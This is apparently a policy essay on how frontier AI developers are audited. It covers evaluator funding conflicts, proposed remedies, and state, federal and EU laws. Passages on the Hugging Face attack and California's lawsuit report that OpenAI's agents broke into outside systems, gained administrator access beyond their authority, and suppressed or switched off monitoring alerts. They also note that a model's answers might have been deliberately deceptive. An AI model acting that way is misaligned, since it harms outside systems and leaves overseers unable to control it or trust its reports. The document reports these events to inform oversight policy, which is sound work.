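That rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

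In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can now afford to be strict. But it competes for staff with the companies it assesses. Barnes said METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

METR accepts no payment from developers except computing credits, which let it use their models without paying for all the computing power. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Some basic audits would cost that much in full.

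OpenAI also supplied the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that the investigators used to read more than 70,000 messages between agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its answers were deliberately deceptive. METR could have paid the $400,000 itself with less than 1% of the money it had just raised. Avoiding OpenAI's model would have been harder, because OpenAI might well have refused to let a rival's model read its internal records.

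Apollo Research normally charges developers for its evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation.

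These rules are sensible, and an evaluator with paying clients can survive when a donor loses interest. But a fixed fee protects the evaluator's independence only on the current job, much like the rating agencies' advance payments. Apollo's published rules also don't require it to disclose how much of its income comes from each developer. A reader would trust a report more if the company it covers supplied 5% of the evaluator's income rather than 60%.

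**Governments** fund some of the work, through their own institutes or by hiring outside groups. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A developer can't cut off this money, though a government that is trying to attract AI companies might.

Insurers and investors may become important clients for auditors. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, has founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits but does not carry them out. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including money from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they aren't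 executives. METR would not accept gifts from current staff. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, and that may well be right, but they could also lose a lot of money if a harsh audit hurt their employer.

### Are donations independent enough?

Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator independent. He examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of them, he writes, grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a Forum member, had worked at OpenAI and at a charity in this network. A METR board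 member had earlier advised Transluce, which now assesses OpenAI alongside METR.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with oil money funded the inspectors. He also applies METR's own test to METR, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Bak-Coleman's evidence concerns connections, and he doesn't identify a finding that those connections changed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which counts against the theory that its donors restrain it. But oversight also has to convince people who don't know the evaluators personally, and Bak-Coleman is right that a charity in the middle of the funding chain may not reassure them.

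The field depends on a small number of donors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Support us* page a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI. If one large donor changed its priorities, several supposedly separate watchdogs could shrink at the same time.

Donors may also push evaluators in the opposite direction from developers, because people who give money out of fear of an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find alarming things. The two pressures may not cancel out, since an evaluator could satisfy donors with grave warnings about AI in general and developers with polite reports on each company. METR's reluctance to invite comparisons between developers would fit this pattern, although METR gave other reasons for it.

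Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. METR disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Disclosing this is much better than hiding it, but the conflict remains and readers have to guess how much it matters. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field was "quite poor overall". Under the forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, evaluators answer a list of questions about conflicts, which at least makes their answers easier to compare.

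### Taking the choice away from the developer

**A levy with outside assignment** is the closest equivalent to the system that worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They calculated in 2025 that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a leading developer would pay about $10 million to $50 million. That would easily cover a thorough audit at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated.

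An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start the fund and provide its initial funding. This might be the quickest way to begin, but companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to stop. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, as would an endowment large enough to run the fund for several years.

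**Rotation** requires a developer to change auditors after a set period. A new auditor has less loyalty to the client and may notice what the old one missed. On its own, though, rotation still lets the developer choose a lenient replacement, as Gujarat's plants could every three years. It would also be difficult in AI, where few teams know how a developer's internal systems work.

**Cooling-off periods** address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors hope to work for a company they assess. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later join companies they evaluated, and that former employees of AI companies may be unable to sell their shares for some time. Apollo's recusal rule addresses the conflict over shares. A ban on joining an assessed company for, say, a year would address the conflict over future jobs, but evaluators already struggle to match the companies' salaries,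 and some good candidates would refuse to accept the ban.

**Auditor liability** raises *P*, the penalty for a false report. It would encourage careful work, and an auditor could be made to repay at least the fee. But the damage from a dangerous model could be thousands of times larger than any auditor's assets, and the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the auditor would go bankrupt before paying in full. Auditors who fear lawsuits might also add so many reservations to their opinions that nobody could use them.

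Insurers have a better reason to want an accurate audit, because they will charge too little and lose money on claims if they rely on a lenient one. Brundage told Kahn that insurers could refuse to cover AI companies, or large businesses that use AI, without an audit. However, an insurer cares about losses only up to its policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the risk of catastrophes too large for any policy to cover. Those catastrophes are the main subject of the safety frameworks.

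An outside body that assigns auditors, pays them and checks a sample of their work would do more than any other remedy, because the developer could no longer reward leniency with money or a new contract. Rotation and cooling-off periods would also help.

### Should private verifiers compete for developers?

Fathom, which also helps to fund AVERI, wants governments to license private verifiers. Its head, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. As Scholl summarises the plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers that choose to join must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they receive partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence.

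There is a good case for this arrangement. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Verifiers could update their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and competition would give them a reason to invent better ones. The legal protection would attract developers who might otherwise avoid outside scrutiny.

Scholl replies that developers will choose whichever verifier is fastest and cheapest, so verifiers will compete to do the minimum that the government allows. Scholl also says that under Fathom's plan, a verifier's only serious penalty is to drop the client, which reduces its own income. An older version of the plan, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, would have let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers.

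The choice of auditor matters more when an audit gives the developer legal protection. An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further than Fathom's partial shield and given developers civil immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims could have lost the right to sue because of a careless audit they had no part in choosing. Governor Newsom signed a later version of the bill, which Senator McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework.

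Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing, so Fathom would have to choose between honest verifiers and inventive ones. This is the strongest part of his argument, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that Fathom could have both. In the experiment's second year, auditors could not compete for plants, yet the more accurate ones earned 50% more than the least accurate. An assigning body could similarly make verifiers compete to impress it instead of the developers, by giving more work to those who find faults that others missed or that it inserted deliberately.

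The Gujarat evidence therefore supports Scholl's criticism of Fathom's design, since licensed auditors who depended on their clients reported what those clients wanted. It doesn't support his conclusion that a market of private verifiers can never put safety first, because the auditors who reported more truthfully under the new system were also for-profit private firms.

### When access is the payment

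An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs access to their models. That access brings interesting work, publications and influence, and a developer can withdraw it without giving a reason. So *V* in the earlier formula can be large even when the fee is zero.

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies was one reason it let them drop out of its four-developer report unannounced.

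SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test the Astra model before its release, although AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations.

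In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment worked on plants that already had a legal duty to let an auditor in. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, yet about 30% of plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. An AI developer without such a duty could pay its full share into a common fund and still give the fund's assessor only four days with a model. The fund should therefore require a minimum period of access, perhaps the 20 business days in AEF-1, and publish the name of any company that offers less.

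## What the law requires

OpenAI could drop its safety drills in 2025 without anyone's permission because they were a voluntary commitment. To make such a commitment a legal duty, a law must specify whom it binds, what an auditor must check, who may do the audit, how often, and what happens to a company that refuses.

By December 2026, Illinois had settled all of this for audits, although its first audits were more than a year away. California, New York and the European Union had settled parts of it. Congress was still discussing a bill, and none of the five had required safety drills.

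### From a vetoed audit to published frameworks

California was nearly the first to require audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would have had to judge how dangerous the model was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

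A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is much gentler. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty for noncompliance (California Governor's Office, 2025). But developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. He accused OpenAI of breaking even this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

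New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws penalize developers for breaking their promises, which is an advance on 2023, but neither requires developers to let an auditor check whether they have kept them. Regulators therefore have to rely on the company's own documents, whistleblowers, or an incident too big to hide.

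### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act is far more specific than the audit clause that OpenAI wrote for itself in 2023.

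| | OpenAI's 2023 clause | The Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | OpenAI | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| What the auditor checks | Test results and safeguards, by either of two methods | Compliance with the Act's main section, including the company's own framework, and the company's internal controls |
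| Who may audit | "Qualified, independent third-parties" | A third party with demonstrated competence, provided that neither side has a financial interest in the other |
| How often | No fixed interval | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later |
| What the public gets | No right to see anything | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days after the company receives it |
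| What follows a breach | Nothing specified | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

**The auditor** must have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor needs no licence or approval from the state, but must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but must not tie the fee to the audit's result.

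The developer must give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It can make auditors read on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. The two sides will sometimes disagree about what is necessary. But auditors have to describe in their report the kind of information they reviewed, so an attentive reader should be able to notice if, say, the company supplied no internal messages.

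The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation, with the company's reasons. It must also assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them the power to do it. This is a good provision because an auditor who took it seriously in 2024 would have asked who at OpenAI could postpone the launch of GPT-4o and whether anyone believed that person would use that power.

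A company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. This is better than the terms of OpenAI's 2026 monitoring review, which did not let the assessors reveal on their own whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

The company sends the state the redacted report too, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the passages most awkward for the company. But the Act exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The company must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

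Under the Act, the auditor checks compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, the public reports on new models and a ban on misleading statements about risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer could fail to report a serious incident and still receive a clean audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report such incidents.

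The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days for publication start when the company receives the report, so the first one may not be public until well into 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping an audit or breaching its framework. The state's emergency management agency can impose penalties itself, but only for lesser violations. For example, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement that identifies the company and its owners. These fines are small for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about bad publicity. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit, which can expose selective reporting, at $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit could pay less in penalties than a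 thorough audit would have cost.

A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, though receiving a bad audit is not an offence. A published audit report that describes such a failure would give the attorney general much of the evidence needed for a case. This makes the audit more useful to the public and gives the developer another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

### Safe, or only compliant?

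Suppose two developers release equally capable models that can help a beginner make a known pathogen but cannot design a new one. The first developer's framework forbids release if a model can give that help, while the second's forbids it only if a model can design a new pathogen. An Illinois auditor would have to report the first developer and could pass the second, though the public faces the same danger from both models.

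The Act requires a company's framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The Act does not set the thresholds, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

A compliance audit can still find important things. One of the ten topics is the risk from models a company uses internally, including models that get around oversight. By 2028, an auditor could ask whether the monitoring a company promised for its internal agents was running, which jobs it covered, and who read the alerts. Nobody outside OpenAI had asked these questions before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

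However, the framework need only cover catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer can comply fully without mentioning smaller break-ins. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than that, so an auditor could consider it only as a sign that the company could not control something worse. A sensible auditor would do so, but the Act leaves that to the auditor's judgement.

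### California regulates the auditors

In 2026 Newsom also signed two bills about the people who do the checking. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Senator McNerney's office says these organizations will have to show expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

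AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits must register, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as one required by another state statute. SB 53 requires no audits, so a registry limited to such audits would have had little to do with frontier developers.

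Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has no register of auditors. California has a register, though it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The two laws could work together, because a developer that has to show Illinois that its auditor is competent could cite the auditor's California registration. Illinois does not ask for registration, however, and registration alone proves little about skill.

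An earlier version of SB 813 would have directly addressed the difference between compliance and safety. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it proposed a state commission that would publish minimum standards for meeting California's legal requirements and advanced standards for going substantially beyond them. Customers could then have seen which standards an auditor had confirmed a system met. Under the final law, whether they can tell depends on what the agency and its working groups produce.

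### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and protect them from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

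Under the code, signatories must test a model for systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for evaluators early enough and found none who were qualified.

The second exception resembles OpenAI's 2023 proviso, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", but is stricter. The developer has to search properly, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, whereas OpenAI's clause would have let it proceed without doing so.

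These are third-party evaluations, not full audits, so the evaluators would not normally find out whether a manager had read the results before approving the launch.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier AI models. It can demand documents from the developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, about 200 times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

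The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, which the Illinois Act mostly leaves out, as well as to check compliance. It would pick the experts, so a developer could not choose a friendly one. But the Commission has no set timetable for evaluations. It may evaluate a model when the documents leave doubts or when its scientific advisers raise an alarm. A developer that gives it no cause for concern might go years without an inspection, whereas Illinois will require a weaker one every year.

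### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

The most ambitious American audit proposal was still a bill at the beginning of December 2026. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. It would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

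CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the bill would require an independent organisation to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The auditor could no longer pass a company just for keeping an undemanding promise. But someone would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and auditors have no agreed standard for that yet.

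In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the audit requirement. CBS News noted that OpenAI had backed state AI laws before but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the bill as a whole.

The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits. A company can sincerely want audits and still prefer one federal rule to several stricter state ones, so OpenAI's support for the audit clause doesn't show how demanding an audit it would accept. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law instead, provided that law requires audits at least as strict.

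The sponsors no longer agree on this point. On 19 November, the Democratic co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections and override only the weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what AI policy the Democrats will pursue, and expect that states may move faster (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership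 in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure and would reject federal standards that stop states from going further.

Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the government check AI models. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with a Republican colleague, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to examine a model before its release. The agency would check whether the model has dangerous cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances for this work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

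The review would test how dangerous the model is, and the agency could delay its release, which no auditor can do in Illinois. The review would not show how the company behaves between releases. The developer could also release the model if the agency missed its deadline, so the review would protect the public only if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

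1. The company's internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

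Banks and other regulated companies have long used this arrangement, according to the National Law Review. It improves on OpenAI's 2023 framework in one respect, because an outsider's findings would go to directors whose job is to see that managers act on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It creates no regulation, penalty or certification process and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It leaves out most of what an enforceable duty would need. A signatory can choose its own auditor, set the scope and keep the report private, because the accord doesn't define independence, prescribe a method or require publication. It also doesn't specify what directors must do when an auditor finds something serious.

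The third layer requires an auditor to find out whether the controls work, not just check paperwork. But the controls need only work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If OpenAI intended to monitor only its riskiest research jobs, as it did before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could find that the monitoring worked as intended.

The signatories accepted in the accord that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. The accord could help legislators do that, because a company that has publicly endorsed independent audits will find it awkward to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

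### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two rules much older and broader than an audit law. The first, the state's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, public nuisance, covers things that harm a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains.

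The first claim is partly about honesty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If the Attorney General can prove this, OpenAI's voluntary safety statements will have had legal force all along, at least to the extent that customers and the public could rely on them. A signatory of the accord that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might face a similar case.

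In its nuisance claim, California argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. Beyond the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and that a swarm of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta also cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor who relies on monitoring logs would first have to establish that nothing had tampered with them.

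OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

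Pusateri's point about other labs may be true, and a court might consider it when deciding what precautions were reasonable. But it doesn't help OpenAI much against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI could have prepared for a danger that every lab has identified.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all its loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI describes its efforts as transparent. If an audit report had existed, it might have settled part of this dispute quickly, because OpenAI would have had to keep a full version that a court could order it to produce.

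California is seeking an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could be enormous.

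The injunction may matter more, because a judge who ruled against OpenAI could order it to change how it tests models and might require outside checks to confirm the changes. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by the end of November.

### Drills and fast tracks are still optional

None of the American laws requires a safety drill. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and which governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. A developer can satisfy both requirements with a written plan that nobody has practised.

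A developer that included drills in its framework would have to hold them, because California already penalises companies that break their own frameworks and Illinois will do so from 2028. OpenAI removed its clause on drills in April 2025, more than eight months before California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. If the clause had still been there then, skipping the drills might have been illegal, though OpenAI could have argued that the yearly minimum was only "recommended".

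A company can still withdraw such a promise fairly easily. Under the Illinois Act, it has to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days after making a material change, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. OpenAI's half-sentence about "a more durable approach" might well have been enough to satisfy the justification requirement.

These laws therefore give a cautious legal department a reason to keep drills out of the framework, because a company can't violate a commitment it hasn't made. Legislators could remove that reason by requiring every large developer to rehearse an emergency once a year and show the auditor the after-action report. Compulsory exercises already exist in the American nuclear industry, where plants must undergo mock attacks every three years.

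The EU code more fully addresses the pressures that OpenAI's drills were supposed to test. Signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and have no incentive to take excessive risks. Anonymous surveys are one way to check whether signatories succeed. Surveys can reveal that staff are afraid to speak up, but not whether a chief executive would listen to them during a launch week.

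Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, could lead to narrower drills. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require developers to be able to stop or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department could reasonably require practice runs, since nobody can be confident that a shutdown works without trying it. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems offered to others.

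The Illinois Act regulates one route for urgent warnings. A large developer must let employees who work on safety incidents report a serious danger anonymously, tell them each month how the investigation is going, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. That protects an employee with a complaint much better than OpenAI's fast-track clause does. But if a company shares the reports only once a quarter, its directors could be unaware of a danger for up to three months, and the company might release the model in that time.

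## How to tell a real commitment from a stated one

Most of these laws mainly require a developer to keep promises it wrote itself, so what it must do depends largely on how it worded them.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People commit themselves by giving up the freedom to back out, or by ensuring that backing out would hurt them. An army that burns the bridge behind it can credibly threaten to stand and fight, because everyone can see that it can't retreat. Promises work the same way. Schelling noted that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because few people would lend it money if they couldn't take it to court.

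OpenAI's 2023 framework gave outsiders no such power. According to *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the framework would work only if the company honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still carry information when speaker and listener want similar things, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in 1982. Their standard example fits safety promises quite well. Let a number between 0 and 1 stand for how much a company would really give up for safety, with every value equally likely. The public wants to trust the company exactly as much as it deserves, while the company wants slightly more trust than that, by an amount *b*. The company can then send at most *N* different messages that anyone should believe, where *N* is the largest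 whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.01, the company can send seven distinct messages. If *b* is 0.1, it can send only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If *b* is 0.25 or more, listeners learn nothing. So when *b* is 0.1, a company can convincingly admit that it is careless, but if it claims to be careful, the public learns only that its level of care is between 0.3 and 1. Listeners don't believe more precise claims because they know a company at 0.6 would say 0.7.

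A company can say more if breaking its word is expensive. Let *G* be what it would gain by breaking a promise, *q* the chance that outsiders find out, *P* what it then loses, and *R* the cost of openly withdrawing the promise first. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

*G* < min(*q* × *P*, *R*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $100 million by launching on schedule, but doing so would break a promise. The breach has a 50% chance of coming to light, which would cost the company $300 million. The average loss is therefore $150 million, so the company should keep its word. But if it can withdraw the promise beforehand and lose only $20 million from bad publicity, it will do that and launch.

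These considerations suggest seven tests for any safety promise:

- **A definite act.** Could a critic and a supporter of the company agree on whether it had done what it promised?
- **A date or trigger.** Can outsiders tell when the promise falls due?
- **Little discretion.** Does the duty apply even if the company would rather it didn't?
- **An outside check.** Can someone independent find out whether the company kept its word?
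- **Published proof.** Does the public get to see the evidence?
- **A cost for breach.** What does the company lose?
- **Difficulty of repeal.** What does it have to do to withdraw the promise?

Definite wording, limited discretion, outside checks and publication all raise *q*. But the tests can't simply be added up, because a promise that passes six of them may still be worth very little if the company can delete it at any time.

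### How OpenAI reworded its audit clause

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations and safeguards "will be audited" by outsiders, as often as its Safety Advisory Group specified or whenever its leadership or board asked. OpenAI thus committed to audits but not to a fixed schedule for them.

In 2025, OpenAI replaced this with several weaker provisions. Outsiders will evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI deems that a release "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". They will test its safeguards if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and "high quality" testing is available. The SAG "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence it receives.

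OpenAI's 2023 wording referred to a cadence of audits, which implies that audits happen, so admitting after a year or so that none had taken place would have been embarrassing. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could say every year that no release had warranted an audit, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its word.

Outsiders also have a different job in the 2025 version. They test the model or its safeguards, whereas the 2023 auditors were supposed to make sure that OpenAI reported its results accurately. OpenAI no longer promises that anyone will check its reports.

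But OpenAI also added promises in 2025. It said it would publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for each major release, subject to redactions. For models that reach its "high" danger level, it requires third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly, and it promises to publish summaries of the main findings. This clause is much firmer than the one on auditing for dangerous capabilities. Security auditing is an established profession with recognised standards, some of which OpenAI names, so good auditors are easier to find for security than for dangerous capabilities. That may be why OpenAI hedged only the capabilities clause, though it doesn't give a reason.

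OpenAI's looser wording did not lead to less outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of the variety of its external testing. But the weaker clause lets OpenAI cut back on outside tests in a bad year without breaking a promise.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. It wrote that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

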